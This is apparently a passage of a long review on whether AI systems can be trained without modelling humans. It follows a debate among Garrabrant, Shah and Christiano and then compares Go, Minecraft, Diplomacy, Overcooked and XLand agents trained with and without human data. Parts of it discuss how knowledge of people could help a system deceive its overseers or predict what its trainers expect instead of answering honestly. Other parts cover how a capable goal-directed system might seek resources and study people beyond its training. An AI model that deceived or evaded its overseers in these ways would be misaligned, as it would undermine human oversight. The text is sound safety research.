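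The comparison supports the claim for technology, which took many generations to accumulate, but not for psychology. Villagers in 400 BCE knew a lot about envy, flattery and lies, and Cannell's agents would too.

The finished AI would also know about people, because once the tests had identified a good design, the developers would train it once more outside the simulation, on human knowledge. The agents' ignorance would therefore be meant to make the test informative, and the result would be useful only if agents that were kind to their neighbours in the simulation were also kind to humanity. Hubinger raised this doubt about another of the 11 proposals, which would train agents together in an environment that rewards cooperation. They might cooperate with one another but not with people, just as people might not cooperate with very different aliens.

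The four designs would leave a system with quite different kinds of knowledge:

| Design | Agents in general | People in general | Particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds | Whatever evolves alongside the system | Only what the design of the world gives away | Almost nothing |
| Behaviorist genie | Approved, simple models | Approved, simple models | Perhaps a limited model of its programmers' intentions |
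| STEM AI | Only what its problems involve | Only what its problems give away | Almost nothing |
| Simulated societies | Detailed models of other agents | A great deal, though the agents would not know that humans exist | Traces of anyone who wrote the world or played a character in it |

### How information about people gets in

Leakage is information about people that reaches a system despite training meant to exclude it. In Cannell's simulated worlds, most leakage would come through the world's design. Human writers would describe each world with help from language models, and a simulator would generate everything else from the text, down to individual characters and blades of grass. Language models learn how characters behave from human writing, so agents who grew up among these characters would learn human psychology without hearing of humans. People might also enter the simulation to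 guide the first agents. A world built from physical rules and random numbers, with no scripted characters, would leak much less.

Tasks can also reveal information about people, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect even abstract puzzles to reveal more if they encode a practical human problem. If a STEM AI received thousands of requests for molecules that remain stable at 37°C and do not damage liver cells, it could infer that its users are warm-blooded and fall ill. That knowledge would hardly help it deceive them. It would learn something more useful for deception if its developers gave it only the problems they had failed to solve, because the pattern would show where human reasoning is weak.

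How much the reward reveals about people depends on who or what calculates it. A program that checks proofs contains only the information its programmers put in it, whereas human ratings supply new information about the raters throughout training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing safety methods could work without human models if an algorithm replaced the human feedback.

Keeping the ratings from the agents would reduce this leak but not eliminate it. Cannell's researchers would use the judges' scores to decide which designs to develop further, and each decision carries a little information about the judges. Choosing one design out of 1,000 can convey at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so fifty such choices would convey at most about 500. A million yes-or-no ratings used directly in training could convey up to a million bits.

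Process feedback would also reveal something about the overseers, unless they could rely only on a core method of reasoning that is not specific to humans. People would be able to apply this method but not write it down as code. Garrabrant thought such a method might exist, and that iterated amplification, done properly, should work almost as well on physics problems if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. An audience member replied that human overseers would always leave unintended traces. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but thought a system might achieve something great before the traces caused trouble.

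The transparency tools in STEM AI could leak knowledge of people in the same way. If developers trained the network to avoid whatever the tools flagged, each correction would give it information about what the overseers were looking for.

Finally, a system can learn about people from the things they make. Christiano observed in 2021 that human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The notation in STEM AI's problems is one such artefact, since counting in tens hints at how many fingers people have. A genie that designed things for use on Earth would encounter roads, farms and factories. Arbital therefore requires a reliable way to tell when the genie is modelling people, including when it is modelling something else that people have partly shaped.

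That would be much harder than preventing thoughts about alien civilisations. Nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out should not damage the rest of the genie's picture of the world. But people have shaped almost everything a useful system would deal with, so a picture of the Earth without them would be full of unexplained objects.

### Keeping secrets from a more capable learner

Christiano decided that hiding information about people was probably not a good way to make AI systems answer honestly. He worries about any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that is becoming more sophisticated. A later version of an AI might work out those facts from clues that an early version could not use. Security engineers call a similar mistake "security through obscurity", which means relying on an attacker not to find out how a system works.

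He thought moderate leakage might do no harm but would make him uncomfortable. Even partial knowledge of people could help a system predict the answers its trainers expected, and training would favour a system that used it. A system that answered honestly might have no use for that knowledge. Training might therefore produce a system somewhere between honest and imitative.

In another case, hiding information would not help. A system might learn to translate its own picture of the world into people's picture of it, and give answers based on theirs, including their mistakes. Christiano argued that the questions and answers used in training would already contain enough information for a system to learn to do this. Developers could not withhold them and still train the system to answer questions.

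This last problem would not affect a STEM AI trained only on computer-checked proofs, because no human answers would enter its training. The concern about increasingly capable learners applies more widely. The data limits what any learner can find out, but developers would be relying on their own estimate of that limit, and the learner might find clues they missed.

Christiano had some hope for another kind of secrecy, in which additional AI systems would take part in training and make the process too complicated for the learner to reason about easily. This complexity could grow as the learner improved, whereas the facts about human nature would stay the same. He also said he might reconsider hiding information about people if other approaches failed.

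Developers who tried such a design would want to measure how much knowledge of people had leaked into it. They could do this for a trait that varies between people. One of Garrabrant's examples was a credit-scoring system that should not take race into account. Developers can train a second network, called an adversary, to predict each applicant's race from the first network's internal activity, and then adjust the first network until the adversary fails. The adversary is not given a new applicant's race, so if it predicts well, the information must have come from the first network.

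The same test doesn't work for knowledge of humans in general. According to a comment under Christiano's post, developers would have to run the entire training process many times, each time with different humans in the world, and see whether an adversary could tell the resulting systems apart. With only one humanity to learn from, an adversary that already knew about people would answer questions about them correctly whether or not the system contained the information.

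Developers could start with an adversary that knows nothing about people and give it too little time or computing power to learn about them on its own. But the system might then store its knowledge of people in a form that such a weak adversary could not read.

Garrabrant thought the right measure might be one that nobody has invented yet, which he called "logical mutual information". An audience member suggested counting only the information about people that does not follow from physics and other background facts, B. This is the conditional mutual information I(M;H|B). It would not count an understanding of gravity as knowledge of how people fall. But it requires the same unknown distribution over possible human natures as the ordinary measure, so developers cannot directly certify that a system is ignorant of people.

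### How much a useful system must be told

Shah's main objection in 2019 was that a system without human models would be much less useful. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and its designers want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities left, so ten bits are enough to pick one behaviour from 1,024. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information about what people want necessarily understands people well.

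Suppose designing a transit system involves 40 independent yes-or-no choices, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible designs. Ten bits of information about what the city wants would still leave more than a billion possible designs.

A system can also infer too much from a small amount of information. A preference for plans with little impact on the world supplies only a few bits of information about how to behave. Shah worried that an AI with an impact penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably never do anything, because it would treat those few bits as a complete specification of how to behave. Kumar and Garrabrant had listed impact measures among the existing safety research that does not rely on human models, along with work on agents that people can safely interrupt. Shah replied that such work shows how a system could be safe, but that nearly all of it would need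 human models to make the system useful as well.

Shah is right that a useful system needs many bits, but some can come from sources other than people. In the transit example, physics and construction costs might settle 25 of the 40 choices, and the planners might write rules that settle another 10. The remaining five choices would leave 32 designs, few enough for the planners to compare themselves.

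A short specification can also determine very complicated behaviour. The rules of Go fit on a page, and everything else a strong player needs to know follows from them, given enough computation. Garrabrant hoped that parts of science could work the same way, for instance by turning building a quantum computer into a set of mathematical questions. He admitted he did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

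Writing the specification may be the hardest part. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, and that they do not see how to automate turning a vague wish into a correct specification without human models. People would have to write the specification themselves or use systems that do not model people. If the transit planners forgot to mention that passengers get tired, the system would not know to keep the stairs short. Shah's objection is therefore strong for tasks whose users can't fully say in advance what they want, but weak for proving a theorem that someone has already stated precisely.

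### Rivals and time limits

Shah also thought that AI without human models was probably feasible technically but not strategically. It would help only if nobody built the most useful systems before researchers had solved the safety problems that come with human models. That would take either very strong global coordination or a single developer who got far ahead and used its AI to prevent others from building dangerous systems. The developer's AI would have to help without considering how society would respond to its actions, so people would need to make the plans and the AI could contribute only particular abilities, such as inventing a new technology. Shah thought this was unlikely, but he was less than 99% confident in ruling it out.

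A commenter on Arbital's entry also doubts that people would give up so much effectiveness for safety. The commenter adds that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that would probably cause harm in some other way. Garrabrant's argument about oversight partly answers this second point, since a ban on thinking about people is meant to help overseers notice such a flaw, though it would not fix it.

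Human data also makes it easier to teach a system to reason. Shah thought that learning from people would usually be much easier than rediscovering reasoning through something like evolution. Hubinger noted that reinforcement learning in complex environments could be expensive compared with training a language model. Garrabrant was less sure that a system could learn much from human reasoning beyond what people already know about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions.

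Garrabrant suggested that AI development might have stayed closer to simple problem-solving if safety researchers had not drawn attention to human preferences. Shah replied that developers would have used human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant agreed that this was probably true.

Shah's last objection concerns systems far more capable than people. He thought that the STEM approach carried less risk than iterated amplification for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, but was much more worried about it at higher levels. A system with goals would probably seek resources, and so have a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. A very capable one could learn about them quickly from its own observations after training, which the choice of training distribution does not control. Developers who had relied on its ignorance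 would then lose that protection, whereas a system trained with close human oversight might have learned to actually try to help.

Garrabrant did not dispute this and said, "I definitely don't want us to do this forever." A limited system might be enough if people needed it only for a limited time. They could use it to solve specific technical problems, and the solutions could make possible a safer approach that is currently impossible. He gave an example, which he called silly, in which an AI invents brain scanning and turns Jupiter into a computer. People could then run the ideal version of iterated amplification, a vast tree of emulated humans who consult one another, instead of training a network to imitate it. Chalmers's proposal is also temporary, since he thought partial ignorance could help with early systems but would be hopeless for the most advanced ones.

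An audience member objected that powerful technology would not remove the danger from later AI systems. Garrabrant accepted that the plan only postpones the problem, because human values have to shape the future at some point, and Shah did not mind postponing it. They disagreed more about how likely the plan was to work. Garrabrant's case requires that an AI can do powerful science without human models, that doing so is safer, and that the results are enough to secure a good future. If each of these were independently 50% likely, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

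Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each of them, and thought that a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant didn't think any existing plan was likely to work. Shah did support steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which is a modest step in the same direction. Developers could do that without a new design or a ban on human models.

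## Experiments that train for the same task with and without human data

Researchers can use games to test how much ability a system loses when it trains without human data. Because a game has fixed rules and a score, they can train two systems on different data and compare the results. The most informative comparisons use Go, Minecraft, the board game Diplomacy and the cooking game Overcooked. Human data gave no lasting advantage in Go, helped a great deal with Minecraft's ordinary controls, and mattered in a different way in Diplomacy and Overcooked, where players had to cooperate.

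### Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. It had first been trained to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games.

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. The program then searches ahead through promising continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π(a). When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, training reduces the penalty

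(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first part is small if the network predicted the winner, and the second is small if it favoured the same moves as the search. The network gradually learns to predict the search's results without searching, which makes the next search stronger.

For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on records of amateur games. The penalty had the same form, but π now assigned all its probability to the move the human had played, and z was the result of the human game. The two training runs are about as closely matched as such experiments get. Apart from the data, the main difference is that the researchers gave the prediction of the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight, to stop the network from memorising the results of particular games.

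Both networks then predicted the moves in a collection of professional games. The human-trained network's top-ranked move matched the professional's 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's matched 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and a larger version's matched 51.3% after 40 days. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee. Training on human games therefore improved the prediction of human moves by about five percentage points (three against the larger version) but gave no lasting advantage in play.

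A network with no data about people could predict half of a professional's moves, even though an empty board offers 361 places to play. Professionals are trying to win, and many positions have one move that is clearly best, so a system that knows the game can predict much of what a good player will do. This knowledge about people follows from background facts, so the conditional mutual information I(M;H|B) would leave it out if B included the rules of Go and the fact that professionals play well. The gap of five points is a crude measure of the knowledge about people that doesn't follow from those facts.

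The comparison on professional games probably understates what human data can teach. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and it predicted moves more accurately, at 60.4%, in amateur games it had not seen. Silver and colleagues give no figure for AlphaGo Zero on amateur games. A comparison on those games would matter more for safety, because amateurs make more mistakes, and most of the arguments about manipulation and audits concern knowledge of human mistakes. A network that has only seen strong play would presumably be worse at guessing which blunder a beginner will make.

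It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the manuscript's text, the human-trained network did, but the manuscript's table gives that network an error of 0.207, against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero and 0.180 for its larger version. Calling every game a toss-up would give an error of 0.25. If the table is right, a system can be worse than another at predicting what people will do but better at predicting how it will turn out for them. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers gave predicting winners a low weight when they trained the human-trained network.

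AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples, rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later came to prefer corner sequences that nobody had known. Researchers also found human chess concepts inside its successor, AlphaZero. Human beginners learn about ladders, which are long chases across the board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training. Before then, a teacher who saw it play well elsewhere on the board might have wrongly assumed that it could read a ladder. This is a small example of the "alien mistakes" that worry the researchers at the AI Security Institute.

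The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it began with human games and used board features that its programmers had designed by hand. Either difference could have held Master back, so the result doesn't establish that human data does lasting harm.

The lack of human games was only a small handicap in Go because the program could generate its own. The larger version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play that many. Each game also produced a winner, so the network could learn even from its first games, when its moves were random.

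### Minecraft

Minecraft is much harder for a beginner. Players explore a procedurally generated world made of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. To get a diamond, they have to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

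In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained an agent to play a video game using videos of people playing it. Online videos show the screen but not the keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and the researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second network on the labeled video to predict the player's next action from past frames alone, and used that network to play.

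Both networks learned from recordings of human play, but predicting the next action was far harder than identifying a past one. When the researchers trained both kinds of network on the same contractor data, the one that could see what happened after each action needed about a hundredth as much data. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because working out which key a player has just pressed mostly requires knowing how the game works, whereas predicting the next key requires inferring what the player intends to do. If they are right, most of those 70,000 hours went into learning about players rather than about Minecraft.

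The resulting network could chop trees and make a few simple items, but it never made stone tools. The researchers trained it further on videos of the first minutes of a game, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.3 million ten-minute games, the agent found diamonds in almost 20% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

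The researchers also ran the same reinforcement learning on a network with random weights. It earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, because chopping one log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would do this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly a billion billion) attempts. Training on human video solved this problem because players routinely hold down the button.

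Baker and colleagues had to maintain the human influence during reinforcement learning, which they did by penalising the agent for drifting from the behaviour it had learned from people. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games. The agent had apparently forgotten later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while still practising the first ones.

Within a year, another agent, DreamerV3, had found diamonds without human data. Its designers announced it in January 2023, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) later described it in *Nature*. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. It gathers experience in the game and also practises in these predictions. The researchers trained ten agents, and all of them found at least one diamond within 100 million steps,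 or about 1,400 hours of play. Each used one graphics processor for nine days, while the VPT network had taken nine days on 720 processors of an older type just to learn from video.

DreamerV3's result does not show that 70,000 hours of human video were unnecessary, because its designers had removed the obstacle that made the video so valuable. DreamerV3 could make a tool with a single action, whereas the VPT agent had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. The designers also made blocks break faster for DreamerV3, because an agent that starts with random actions would hardly ever hold a button for long enough.

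The simpler controls probably account for a large part of the difference between total failure in the VPT experiment and some success in the DreamerV3 experiment, although the two experiments also used different algorithms. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 study, gives one point for each of 12 milestones up to the diamond, with small adjustments for health. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, and an older standard algorithm called PPO averaged 5.1. PPO also had no human data, yet it got well beyond collecting logs.

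DreamerV3 was still unreliable, finding diamonds in only 0.4% of games at the end of its training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap returned to human data with Dreamer 4. It learned from 2,541 hours of contractors' play and practised only inside its own world model before the researchers tested it in the real game.

| | VPT (2022) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
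|---|---|---|---|
| Human play in training | About 70,000 hours of online video and 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| The agent's own play in training | About 14 billion frames, or roughly 200,000 hours | 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours | None in the real game |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified crafting and faster block-breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
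| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games in which it found a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The agents differed in nearly everything above the bottom row, so that row should not be read as a ranking. The VPT agent, for example, had about 140 times as much of its own play as DreamerV3. A fairer comparison is between Dreamer 4 and a VPT agent that learned only from video, without reinforcement learning. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, while that VPT agent normally got no further than sticks, which it made in 53%.

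The return to human data had a practical purpose, which was to let robots learn from recordings of competent people and avoid the early failures of trial and error. A half-trained agent can die in Minecraft thousands of times without harm, but a half-trained robot may break something or hurt someone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover Dreamer 4, compares the method to how developers train language models.

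Dreamer 4 also suggests that general knowledge from human data helps a model play Minecraft, but that knowledge of Minecraft itself helps more. Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from general text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after training on the contractors' play. It did better than a network trained from scratch to imitate the contractors, but worse than one that first learned to predict Minecraft video and then to imitate them.

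Whether a world model has to learn about people depends on how its designers present the recordings. If it receives each action the player took, it only has to predict how the game will respond, but if it sees video without actions, it also has to allow for what the player might do next. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, Dreamer 4's predictions gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added. Hafner and colleagues hope to train later versions on plentiful ordinary web video, which has no recorded actions. This could make it easier to teach the system about the physical world, but it would probably teach it more about people too.

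None of these results measures how well DreamerV3 could predict a human player. For VPT, there is indirect evidence that the network learned the habits of a particular group. It kept improving at predicting players in online videos it had not seen, but after seven passes through the training data it began to get worse at predicting the contractors. The contractors may have played differently, or their screens may have looked different. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also gave the network transcripts of what players were saying. They could then weakly steer its behaviour with words, which suggests that it was beginning to connect what people say with what they are about to do.

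### Diplomacy

The agents in Minecraft did not need anyone's cooperation to succeed. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which often belongs to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to show whom they trust through their moves.

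*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a network called DipNet on more than 150,000 games of Diplomacy played by people, then improved a version of it through self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play alone.

In a two-player version of the game, DORA became better than any human. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had settled into a way of playing radically different from the human one, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

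Game theory explains why the number of players matters so much. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Self-play tends towards an equilibrium, because an agent that could do better against its copies will learn to. Suppose that a game has two players and that whatever one gains, the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's gain when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then

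u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂)

Each step holds because one player replaces a best reply with some other strategy. For example, y₁ is the second player's best reply to x₁, so switching to y₂ cannot hurt the first player. The chain ends where it began, so all the values are equal. A player who learned x₁ therefore does just as well against an opponent who learned y₂ separately as against one who plays y₁. An opponent who doesn't play an equilibrium strategy can only do the same or worse, so a Go program does not need to know how people play in order to beat them.

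A system could still benefit from knowing its opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, a player who knows this can always choose paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. So a model of human behavior can help a player who wants to exploit people's habits win more, even in a game where the player could break even without it.

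The guarantee disappears when players have interests in common. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each of these is an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. An agent that learned to drive only among copies of itself could not find out which side the locals use. If a game had ten independent conventions of this kind, the agent would match all of them by chance once in 1,024 attempts. Ten bits of information about people would be enough for the agent to match them every time, but it could not get that information from more self-play.

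Diplomacy contains many such conventions. Support for a neighbour's attack is wasted unless the neighbour orders the same attack on the same turn, and a retreat from a border is a peace offering only if the neighbour reads it that way. Having more than two players doesn't always cause this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that self-play produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players don't need allies.

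Later agents combined self-play with human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an approach that begins with a policy τ that imitates human players. The agent then looks for a policy π that does well on

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected result, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices have moved from what people would do. The number λ sets how strongly the agent is penalized for that difference. When λ is zero, the agent ignores human habits, and when λ is very high, it imitates people. Baker and colleagues used the same type of penalty in Minecraft, where it preserved the agent's existing skills. In Diplomacy, the penalty keeps the agent close to the conventions of the people it will play with.

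Researchers found that planning with this penalty could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, while playing much better. In Go, the better player had been the worse predictor of human moves. The difference makes sense if human players also plan within a set of conventions. A system that can't plan will miss moves that people find by thinking ahead, even if it has learned the conventions, and planning without the conventions will lead it to expect the wrong moves from other players. If so, a developer who trains a system to play Diplomacy very well will also make it very good at modeling the people who play.

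### Overcooked

In Overcooked, players share a single score, so they have no reason to deceive each other. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen have to collect onions, cook soup, put it in dishes and serve it without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the game to find out whether an agent needs to learn about people to work with them. (This is the same Shah who later debated human models with Garrabrant.)

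Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained a network to imitate human players and used it as a partner. This network is a deliberate human model of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. The self-play agents did significantly worse with it than agents that had trained with it. The same pattern appeared, though less strongly, when the agents were paired with real people. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what the other cook was doing, whereas the self-play agents acted as if their partner would play the way they do.

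In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the learned agent with a planning algorithm that chooses its moves using a given model of its partner. Taking the human into account helped only when the planner had the exact model controlling the partner. No developer will ever have an exact model of a real cook, so this result is a reason for caution about how much a rough model can help.

Strouse and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent could learn to work with people without any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses self-play to produce a pool of partners with different habits and levels of skill, then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Because the new agent can't rely on any one partner's habits, it has to learn to adapt. This agent worked better with people than one trained with a partner that imitated human play.

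A pool of this kind contains only partners who are trying to score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of the problem this causes. A human cook who dislikes onions wants to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixture that is worth nothing. The study recommends adding partners with a range of preferences to the pool, including preferences that lower the score. This can be done without human data, but somebody has to think of the preferences, because nothing in the rules of the game would lead an agent to expect a cook who dislikes onions.

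Another approach gives the agent practice with many different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 human users. In one kitchen, only the agent trained on diverse conventions scored higher with human partners than an expert human did, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study had so few users.

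The most relevant recent work, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), varies the training environment instead of the partner. Jha and colleagues generate new kitchens by taking the walls of one of five standard layouts, placing the pots, plates, onions and serving points at random, and rotating the result. An agent trains across these kitchens with a single partner. It then cooperates better with real people than agents from competing methods do, even though it never trained with a person.

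This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant proposed in 2019. A plausible explanation is that varied kitchens rule out conventions that depend on a particular layout. In one fixed kitchen, two agents can agree that the first always goes clockwise. A new kitchen may have no clockwise route, so they need habits that work nearly everywhere, such as stepping aside for someone carrying a pot. People need the same habits in their own kitchens. If this explanation is right, the agents learned something that applies to people without learning it from them, much as AlphaGo Zero learned to predict professionals.

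Training in generated kitchens also takes very little computation. The whole process runs at 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so an agent could take as many steps in about ten minutes as DreamerV3 took in nine days. Minecraft is far more complicated to simulate, but the difference shows how much the computation needed to train without human data depends on the computation needed for each step of experience.

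Information about people can be hard to keep out of testing, however. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trains agents through self-play on 6,000 generated kitchens and tests them in five new ones, where their partner is a simulated human player that earlier researchers had adjusted to match human data. The agents never learn from this partner, but developers who use such a test to choose between training methods let in a little information about people, as the judges do in Cannell's simulated societies. More importantly, developers need a human model or actual humans to find out whether an agent can work with people at all.

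### What human data was for

In Minecraft, human data mainly showed the agent how to reach rewards that it would almost never have found by chance. Although this information came from players, most of it was about the game. Developers could get it in other ways, by simplifying the controls or by running many more trials, so a system could in principle learn the skill without learning a model of people. In Diplomacy, the human data supplied information about the players themselves. An agent that needs to know which conventions people follow has to learn about people.

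This makes the first kind of task much more promising for developers who want to avoid human models. Leaving out human data is easiest when a computer can simulate the task quickly and score the result automatically, and when an untrained agent can earn some reward. Go meets all three conditions. Minecraft played with a mouse and keyboard fails the third, and a robot task in a real kitchen fails the first and third. In cooperative tasks, generated partners and worlds can teach an agent to be adaptable, but the agent can't learn from them what a particular group of people expects or wants.

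The pattern also partly supports Shah's claim that the task matters more than the source of the data. AlphaGo Zero won without human games because its task was to beat an opponent. DORA was trained similarly, but its success in the seven-player game depended on how the other players interpreted its moves. A developer who replaced human data with self-play would have a reason to bring the human data back if they then wanted the system to negotiate.

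Games are a favourable test of training without human data, though. Researchers chose them partly because they have clear rules and scores, which most useful work lacks. AlphaGo Zero received the complete rules of Go, so its simulated games matched the real game exactly. Nobody can give a system the complete rules of how a city works, so a transit plan that succeeds in simulation may fail in practice. Even in Minecraft, people wrote the list of milestones that earned a reward, which amounts to an outline of the solution. A general system would need something to replace that list for every task.

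Most of these agents also learned only one game, unlike the agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, which generates a great variety of games. The Go results don't show whether a system could learn chemistry, programming and engineering from generated tasks and still know little about people. The Go network trained on human games is also no guide to language models, because it learned where people put stones, which is a human model only in a narrow sense, and had no data about what people believe or fear.

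The games provide even less evidence about safety. In Go, the rules decide who has won, so a program gains nothing by making a bad move look good to a judge. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about tasks in which human approval is part of the test. To find out whether such a test is more trustworthy when the system knows nothing about people, researchers would have to show human judges the work of two equally capable systems, one with a human model and one without, and count how many of each system's mistakes the judges caught.

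## Agents raised in generated worlds

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it learned only Go. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's attempt to train more general agents by generating new games and new places to play them. XLand's agents had no human text, video or records of play to learn from, so they are a fairly direct test of what Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested two years earlier.

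### How XLand builds a task

To build the terrain, the generator picks the size of a rectangular area and fills it with ready-made tiles, including ramps that lead to higher floors. Rules about which tiles can be neighbours keep the area connected. Even a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The generator then adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

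Next, every player gets a goal made of simple conditions, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can have several options joined by "or". If s is the state of the world, and φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when condition j of option i is true and 0 when it is false, the player's reward at each step is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

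The minimum is 1 only if all of an option's conditions are true, and the maximum is 1 if this is true of at least one option. Hide-and-seek needs one condition per player. The seeker has to see the hider, and the hider has to stay out of the seeker's sight. With about 200 possible conditions, and three options of three conditions in each goal, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

Finally, the generator chooses which agent controls each of the other players. At first there were only two candidates, one that stood still and one that moved at random. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and the best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players for the next. No agent could see another player's goal.

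Most tasks made this way are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, the agent tries it ten times, and the system compares the results with those of a player that acts at random. The system keeps the task if the agent seldom scores highly but usually beats the random player, and the random player does badly. The thresholds for these conditions change during training. Several agents train in parallel, and when one becomes better than another across the range of tasks, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker agent. When the researchers removed this selection of tasks, the score at the tenth percentile of test tasks, which reflects how agents do on tasks they find hard, fell by about 65%.

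According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps. A game has 900 steps and would take two minutes in real time, so the training comes to roughly 850 years of play.

The final agents earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve. This required only one rewarded step out of 900, but the agents averaged 585 rewarded steps on tasks that the researchers had written by hand. They could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, although neither was among their training games. In one world without a ramp, an agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed it. The agents did badly where the world broke a pattern that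 had held throughout training. For example, they fell into pits they could not get out of, because no training world had contained such pits.

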